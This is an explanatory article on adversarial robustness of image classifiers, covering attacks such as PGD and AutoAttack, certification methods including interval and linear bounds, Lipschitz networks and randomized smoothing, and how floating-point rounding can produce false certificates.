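# Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees of adversarial robustness within a bounded perturbation region

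## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. It is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer when somebody slightly alters the input to cause a mistake. Most research on adversarial robustness concerns neural networks that classify images, because a network that is accurate on ordinary photographs can fail on altered copies that a person could not tell from the originals. Researchers offer two kinds of guarantee against such failures. A worst-case guarantee covers every change up to a stated size, while a probabilistic guarantee covers all but a small fraction of changes drawn at random.

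A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and the output is ten scores. The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A small change to the input may change the scores a lot, so a large margin does not by itself make a classifier robust.

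In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class. They used a standard optimisation method to approximate this change, and found one that worked for every sample and every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled all the altered images "ostrich". The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples, and found that a fairly large share of them also fooled networks trained with other settings or on other data.

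Random changes did much less harm than crafted ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) made a small network wrong on every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 made the network wrong on 5% of them. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

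*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers also have this problem, which many readers took for a flaw of deep networks in particular. For a linear classifier, the gap between the effects of crafted and random changes is easy to calculate. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of 3,072 input values, all with weights of the same size w, and each value may move by up to ε. An attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 3,072wε. Independent random moves, uniform between −ε and ε, mostly cancel, and their combined effect has a standard deviation of only 32wε. Random moves are therefore very unlikely to erase a margin of 1,000wε, which is about 31 standard deviations, but an attacker can easily do so.

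### The perturbation region

Anyone who claims that a classifier is robust has to say which changes to the input the claim covers. Someone allowed to repaint a whole image can always change the classifier's answer, and should be able to, since the new image can show something else. The usual choice of perturbation region is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a radius ε of the original.

The ℓ∞ ball limits how much any single value can change. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide by 255 before passing it to the network. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move at once, each by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the full range. The ℓ2 ball limits the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse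 Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested most of their CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the rest at an ℓ∞ radius close to that or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can move one colour value by half its range or every value by about 2.3 steps. The first of these changes falls outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and the corners of that ball lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original image, so neither region contains the other.

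Both balls approximate the set of images that look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose the ℓ∞ ball for that reason and called for richer notions of similarity. The radius also has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same throughout the region. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could then identify what it showed. Even at a radius of 8/255, the region around one CIFAR-10 image contains up to 17 to the power 3,072 different image files, a number with almost 3,800 digits, so checking them one by one is impossible.

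### Three demands on the same region

Worst-case robustness, the strictest requirement, means that the classifier's answer is correct at every point of the region. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) express this in terms of the margin, so that a classifier is robust at an input if its lowest margin in the region is above zero.

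The definition of probabilistic robustness uses a perturbation distribution, for example one that makes every point of the region equally likely, and a tolerance ρ, say 1%. A classifier meets this standard if a change drawn from the distribution causes a wrong answer with probability at most ρ. A still looser standard requires only that the loss be low on average over the random changes. The loss is a number that is low when the correct class scores far above the others and high when it scores below them. Developers pursue a low average loss when they train a network on images with random noise added.

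An input with only two values is enough to show how the three demands differ. If distance is measured in units of ε, the changes a and b to those values each run from −1 to 1, and the possible changes form a square with the original input at its centre. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is 10 × (1.8 − a − b). The margin is 18 at the centre and falls to zero along a line that cuts off the top right corner of the square. Beyond that line the classifier is wrong. The cut-off triangle has an area of 0.02 and the square has an area of 4, so one random change in 200 lands in the triangle. The classifier therefore meets the probabilistic demand at a tolerance of 1%. Its average loss is also low, at about 0.012 under the usual cross-entropy loss, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that scores both classes equally. But it fails the worst-case demand, because the margin at the corner is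 −2.

The main disagreement between the two approaches is whether that triangle matters. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues that worst-case training does not distinguish between rare and common harmful changes, and so gives up accuracy to guard against rare events. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level. An attacker, however, can reach the bad corner of the square directly by following the downward slope of the margin, rather than drawing changes at random.

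### How an attack searches the region

Following the slope is also how the standard attack works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same calculus that trains a network, but it holds the network fixed and adjusts the input. In the ℓ∞ ball it goes as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point in the region.
2. Work out, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
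3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has moved further than ε back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answer is wrong or the allotted number of steps runs out.

An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of full size ε and is a weaker attack than PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks with ε = 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of unchanged test images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

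The number of steps PGD needs to find an error varies from image to image. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of three steps at a radius of 4/255 on an undefended network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On defended networks, some images took thousands. With a fixed step size, PGD may also jump back and forth between two points on the edge of the region, and once it returns to a point it will repeat the same path forever. Doldo and colleagues stop a run when they detect such a cycle, because further steps from that start are useless. The region may still contain errors that the run did not find.

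Croce and Hein traced other failures of PGD to its loss function. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, the slope of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without altering a single answer. They therefore built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings:

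- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same method with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled;
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- a random search that uses no slopes at all.

AutoAttack runs four different attacks and counts a network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Using different attacks matters because one published network had 89.5% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. Across 49 published networks, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

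Attacks can also be used to build defences. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack each training image using the current network, then adjust the network to lower its loss on the altered image. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two layers. The inner layer finds the highest loss within the region around each image, and the outer layer chooses the network that minimises the average of those losses over the data. PGD approximately solves the inner layer. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. The attack used in training has to be strong enough. Networks trained at this radius on one-step attacks learned to handle only the narrow set of changes those attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, to 87.3% from the 95.2% that the same architecture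 reached with normal training.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Reports of robustness commonly include three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has searched the region. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that analyzes the whole region at once, has proved that no point in the region causes an error. The most important measure is the true worst-case accuracy, but nobody can compute it for most networks because finding the lowest margin exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

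For one fixed network, one test set and one region, the four always stand in the same order:

certified ≤ true worst-case ≤ attacked ≤ clean

A sound verifier certifies only safe inputs, so certified accuracy cannot exceed the true robust accuracy. No attack that stays inside the region can find an error on a safe input, so attacked accuracy is at least as high as the true robust accuracy. The unchanged image is also in the region, so an input that the network already gets wrong counts as a failure under attack too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) states the first two relations as bounds on the error rate, with each adversarial example raising the lower bound and each certificate lowering the upper bound.

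A network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the gap between the two depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network that Melis and colleagues trained with verification in mind had a clean accuracy of 53.7%, an attacked accuracy of 36.7% and a certified accuracy of 35.8%, so its true worst-case accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The adversarially trained network that served as its teacher scored 73.6% clean and 42.0% under attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the ten images they tried within 1,000 seconds each. Its true worst-case accuracy could be close to 42% or far below it.

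One network's certified accuracy can exceed another network's accuracy under attack. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a second network from the same work had a certified accuracy of 93.98%, while its teacher's accuracy under attack was 93.83%.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A classifier is robust in the worst case if it classifies every point in the perturbation region correctly. An attack tests only some of these points, so it can disprove robustness by finding an error, but finding none does not prove robustness. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note that the loss an attack achieves cannot exceed the true worst-case loss, and they call the difference the network's obscurity to that attack. A defence can therefore score well either by removing adversarial examples or by making them hard to find. Using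 a search method that does not need exact gradients, Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from 75% to under 10%, and that of one ImageNet defence from 75% to zero.

The evidence for a more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere" by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, looked good. It feeds a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers, without adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained it from the published code and reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that it kept an accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. Its gradients also seemed meaningful, because an attack that started from a blank image and aimed at "cat" produced something cat-like, as tends to happen with networks that really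 are robust.

The defence suffered from gradient masking, which means that the local gradient does not point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The random noise made the loss surface irregular, and the rule for combining the layers also obscured the direction to those examples. Zhang and colleagues addressed these problems one at a time, on a sample of 100 images. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. They then replaced the combining rule with a plain average, attacked that easier version and tested the altered images on the real defence, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise reduced it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. None of these techniques was new. AutoAttack had missed the errors because it is a fixed suite, and this defence required an attack adapted to it. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack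 only as a minimum test.

Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single error inside a certified region refutes the certificate, whereas one more adversarial example does not contradict a reported attacked accuracy, which already allows for failures. The refutation holds only if the altered input really lies inside the certified region. Zhang and colleagues reported incorrect results in their first version because a bug, which Fort found, had let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. They now save the final altered images to disk and use a separate program to test them against the original defence and data.

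## How can robustness be proved for every point in a region?

A region contains too many altered copies of an image to check individually, so verifiers calculate a lower bound on the margin across the whole region. If this bound is positive, no permitted change can alter the answer. Methods differ in how close the bound is to the true minimum margin and in how long they take to compute it.

### Why a lowest margin exists

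A closed norm ball is compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and extends only a finite distance from its centre. A neural network made of weighted sums and ReLUs, where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, is continuous. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its lowest value somewhere in the set. Every image therefore has at least one altered copy in the ball where the margin is lowest, and the network is robust across the ball exactly when that margin is above zero.

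A classifier that is right at every point of a closed ball is right by at least some fixed margin, which leaves room for proofs that use approximations. There may be no such margin if the ball excludes its boundary. For example, the function 1 − |x| is positive for every x strictly between −1 and 1, but it gets arbitrarily close to zero near the ends.

Compactness also guarantees that a finite number of checks would be enough. If the margin is positive at every point in the ball, continuity keeps it positive in a small neighbourhood of each point, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the ball. Compactness does not determine how many checks are needed or where to make them, but a Lipschitz constant makes it possible to choose them. This is a number L such that moving the input by a distance r never changes the margin by more than L × r. A check that finds a positive margin m therefore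 covers every point closer than m/L.

Checking enough individual points is impractical for images. Checking only the centre of an ℓ∞ ball proves robustness if the margin there exceeds L × ε. Halving the required margin takes two check points along each dimension, at ε/2 on either side of the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 dimensions, that makes 2 to the power 3,072 checks, a number with 925 digits. Verifiers therefore compute bounds that hold for a whole set of points at once.

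De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, distinguishes complete verifiers from incomplete ones. A complete verifier finds the exact minimum of the margin over the region, so given enough time it always determines whether the model is robust there. An incomplete verifier finds only a lower bound on that minimum. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

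### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Let the original input be (0.5, 0.5) and the ℓ∞ radius 0.1, so that x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The hidden layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and d = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is

ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(d).

At the original input s is 0.5 and d is 0, so the margin is 0.5.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest incomplete verifier. It replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit, and works forward from the input:

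1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. So s lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and d between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. ReLU(s) also lies between 0.3 and 0.7, while ReLU(d) lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so IBP fails to prove robustness. IBP ignores the link between s and d, so it combines values that cannot occur together. The sum s reaches 0.3 only when both inputs are 0.4, whereas d reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4.

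This loss builds up in a deep network. When a layer adds several intervals, the width of the result is the sum of their widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Positive and negative weights therefore never cancel, even where the actual values would. Melis and colleagues explain that the resulting box grows with every layer and contains many outputs the network could not produce. However, IBP takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. It is useful mainly for networks trained to keep these intervals narrow.

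### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces each ReLU with a straight line instead of an interval, which preserves the link between s and d. In the small network s is always positive, so ReLU(s) is simply s and needs no approximation. The sign of d can go either way. Over the range from −0.2 to 0.2, the graph of ReLU(d) is flat up to zero and then rises to 0.2. The straight line joining its two ends is 0.5d + 0.1, and the graph never goes above it. Hence 2 × ReLU(d) is at most d + 0.2, and

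margin ≥ s − d − 0.2 = 2x₂ − 0.7.

The x₁ terms cancel. The right-hand side is lowest when x₂ is 0.4, where it equals 0.1. This is positive, so the network is robust throughout the region. Repeating both calculations for other radii shows that intervals prove robustness for radii below 0.083, while linear bounds prove it for radii below 0.125. At a radius of 0.125, the actual margin reaches zero at the input (0.625, 0.375).

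For a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line below its graph if its weight in the sum is positive, and with a line above its graph if the weight is negative. The new expression can only be lower than the margin.
3. Substitute the formulas for the previous layer, which gives a weighted sum of that layer's outputs.
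4. Repeat until the expression contains only the input values.
5. Find its minimum over the region. For an ℓ∞ ball, this is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

For 2x₂ − 0.7, the last step gives 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 again.

In the second step, the line above the graph should join the two ends, but the line below can be αd for any slope α between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin were 0.1 + 2 × ReLU(d) − d, which equals 0.1 + |d| and so is never less than 0.1. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.1, but a slope of 0.5 gives 0.1, which proves robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α-CROWN, which adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound as far as possible.

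### Splitting the region

For some networks, no choice of slope is enough to prove robustness. One example is the margin 0.05 + ReLU(d) − 2 × ReLU(d − 0.1), again with d between −0.2 and 0.2. Its true minimum is 0.05, but the best linear bound is −0.05, because the line above ReLU(d − 0.1) has to cover a wide range and is well above the graph in the middle.

Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem on the sign of d. If d is zero or less, both ReLUs output 0 and the margin is exactly 0.05. If d is zero or more, ReLU(d) equals d, and d − 0.1 ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1. The line above ReLU(d − 0.1) becomes 0.5d, and the lower bound is 0.05 + d − d = 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete.

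The same split gives the exact minimum margin for the earlier network. Where d is zero or less, the margin equals s, which is at least 0.3. Where d is positive, it equals 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.5, whose lowest value is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. The linear bound of 0.1 was therefore already exact.

In general, a branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of cases. It discards a case when the lower bound on the margin is positive and splits it again when the bound is negative. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it stops and reports a counterexample. The procedure must finish, because once a case has no undecided ReLUs, the margin is a weighted sum whose minimum is easy to compute exactly. But n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases, and an image classifier may have thousands of undecided ReLUs.

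The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The β refers to a way of including each case's condition in the final minimisation. For example, in the case where d is zero or more, the verifier may subtract β × d from the margin for any β of zero or more. Within the case, this cannot raise the expression, so the bound remains valid. Outside the case, it raises the expression, which keeps irrelevant inputs from lowering the minimum. The developers have also added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every valid input satisfies. For smaller networks, they use a general-purpose mixed integer programming solver, which represents the on or off state of each ReLU as a whole number.

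The problem remains hard even with branch and bound. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which De Palma gives as the reason for using incomplete verifiers. A problem set that Ladner and colleagues describe shows why it is so hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated random 3-SAT logic puzzles and turned each one into a small ReLU network. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true".

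A ReLU can test a clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 if the values break the example clause and 0 if they satisfy it. Further ReLUs detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which the specification rules out. The network then has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do. The theorem is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't show how many practical networks are easy to verify.

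### What verifiers managed in 2026

In July 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,373 problems in the main track of the annual verification competition, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

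The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
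| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region itself, and halving every range gives 32 boxes. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

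In the competition, verifiers proved properties of image classifiers with thousands of inputs and a few million parameters. The CIFAR-100 set is harder than a random sample of images because its organisers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove. But the developers of those networks had used CROWN during training, which makes verification much easier. Splitting clearly matters. The entry SuperSimple, which used an attack followed by linear bounds without any splitting, proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties and only 54 of those for ACAS Xu, although it also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

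The best tool, α,β-CROWN, sometimes runs out of time even on networks trained for verification. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran it on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems overall, and on 14% for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. Kaulen then picked 60 problems for the competition, deliberately over-representing slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38. Networks with ordinary adversarial training, such as the teacher network of Melis and colleagues, are even harder to verify.

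Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, remain hard to verify. The α,β-CROWN team made the competition's two vision transformers unusually shallow and narrow, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The competition's text problems verify only a small classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 units, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model converts a sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers each, and the verifier checks the classifier on the smallest box that contains all those lists. A proof covers everything in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

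### Certification by Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to give up analysing each image separately. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin over all inputs, then no change smaller than

certified radius = margin / L

can alter the answer. A developer computes L once for the network, and each image then takes only one run of the network and a division. With more than two classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, repeat the calculation for every wrong class and keep the smallest radius.

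In the two-input network, the margin changes fastest where it equals 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.5. Moving each input by up to r changes this by at most 4r, so L is 4 for the ℓ∞ norm. The certified radius is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, the same limit as before. For the ℓ2 norm, L is √10, or about 3.16, and the certified radius is about 0.158.

Finding the smallest valid L for a large network is too hard, so certifiers multiply the constants of the individual layers. Under the ℓ2 norm, a weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product is always a valid L, but it can be far larger than the smallest one. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the spectral norms is 100. After many such layers, the certified radius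 would be practically zero.

Hu and colleagues avoid this waste by building the network from layers that use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Every such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. The hidden layer of the two-input network is also an orthogonal matrix, multiplied by the square root of 2, which is why multiplying that network's layer constants happens to give the exact ℓ2 value.

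The other parts of the network must not stretch distances either. Hu and colleagues replace ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some of the numbers in each layer and leaves the rest unchanged. They also prove that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one step horizontally or vertically. It does not use the attention mechanism of transformers, which has no simple Lipschitz bound.

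Training requires heavy computation because an ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Earlier designs used slow operations to rebuild an orthogonal matrix at every step. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current matrix by one that is almost exactly a small rotation. Because the steps are small, they can approximate the rotation with a few matrix products. They correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

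This made much larger networks possible. BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2025, had 86 million parameters for ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues trained versions with one and two billion. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the largest certifies 22.4% of test images and classifies 41.0% of unchanged images correctly. The earlier LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, reached 14.2% and 18.8%. At the smaller radius of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network has a certified accuracy of 41.2%, against 40.7% for BRONet trained with additional computer-generated images. Going from one to two billion parameters still helped, but only by 1.3 percentage points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

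These results also apply to small regions. The largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is 108/255, or 0.42, about a quarter of the distance from an image to the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. De Palma notes that Lipschitz bounds work best for the ℓ2 norm, as does randomized smoothing, which certifies a network by adding random noise to its inputs. Interval and linear bounds are still the usual tools for ℓ∞ regions.

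### When rounding breaks a proof

Most of these proofs apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Rounding can affect both the radius the certifier calculates and the scores the network calculates.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, turned this into an attack. They began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error. They moved the input by the computed certified radius in the most harmful direction, then tried thousands of perturbations that differed only in their last digits. The attack succeeded if a change flipped the answer while its computed length was within the certified radius. With exact arithmetic, the success rate would be zero, but on random linear classifiers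 it levelled off at around 50%. The rate fell to around 5% when they also required the true length of the change to be within the radius.

For neural networks they used the looser test, based on the computed length. They first found an adversarial example very close to the decision boundary, then ran a verifier to try to prove robustness at exactly that distance. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a tiny network with one hidden unit. A mixed integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units. These errors are at the very edge of what the verifier could prove, so they are weak evidence about images with a comfortable margin.

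Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small fixed amount from every certified radius is not safe, because the rounding error depends on the number of operations and the size of the values. They constructed a linear classifier whose radius was wrong by about 1,000. To fix the problem, they use rounded interval arithmetic, which stores each intermediate result as an interval, rounds its ends outwards and reports the lower end of the final radius. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

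Interval arithmetic makes the certifier's calculation safe, but the network still rounds when it runs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct and had written with exact fractions to avoid rounding. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, even though Lipschitz bounds usually understate robustness and so leave some margin for the network's rounding errors. These false certificates appeared only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii, which are between 0.141 and 0.3.

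An attacker who can choose the weights, however, can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added one million to every output of the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost completely cancel, and the certificates stay the same. But float32 numbers near one million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to one million and then subtracting one million gives 0 instead of 0.03. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

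A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so the network as the computer runs it has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray's repair keeps the constant of the exact network and accounts for rounding separately, in three steps:

1. Start from the computed margin at the original input and subtract the largest possible rounding error there. The result is a lower bound on the exact margin.
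2. Subtract L × ε, which gives a lower bound on the exact margin at every point of the region.
3. Subtract the largest possible rounding error anywhere in the region. The result is a lower bound on the margin that the computer will actually calculate.

If the final number is positive for every wrong class, the image is certified. Murray bounds the rounding errors by tracking them through the network layer by layer, and also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format. The method needs estimates of the spectral norms that are never too low, so it can't use the popular power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Murray instead multiplies each matrix repeatedly by its own transpose, which gives a bound that approaches the true value from above, and tracks the rounding in that calculation too.

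This certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table shows its effect on certified accuracy. The results in the last column use an extra run of the network at higher precision to estimate the rounding errors more tightly.

| Test set | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With the high-precision run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
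| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost the most because its input images have many values and the radius is small. The bound on rounding grows with the overall size of the input, while the term L × ε grows with the radius, so rounding matters more for this network. Another network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, lost less than one percentage point.

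The repair has so far been applied only to small networks, with at most twelve hidden layers of up to 1,024 units each. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it. The bounds also become useless when the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the relative rounding error, approaches 1, and the method certified nothing in the 16-bit format that Murray tested. Hu and colleagues train their billion-parameter networks in bfloat16, a format with only 8 significant binary digits. If the network also rounded every sum to that precision when in use, the product would be 16 for a layer 4,096 units wide.

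Ordinary programming errors are another risk. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN did so once. The organisers also tightened their rules on rounding. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the altered input had to lie strictly inside the region, and the organisers ran it through a fixed version of the network software. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

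## How does randomized smoothing certify large models?

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any size or design because it uses only the network's answers. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how far the input can move before that answer could change. Interval bounds, linear bounds and Lipschitz constants depend on the computations inside each layer, so they can't certify large networks unless developers design or train those networks for verification.

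### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base model. It makes noisy copies of an image by adding to each of the image's values an independent random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base model gives most often on such copies.

Let pA be the probability that the base model gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every point whose ℓ2 distance from the input is less than

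R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Lécuyer et al. and Li et al. had already proved guarantees for Gaussian noise, but with smaller radii for the same probabilities.

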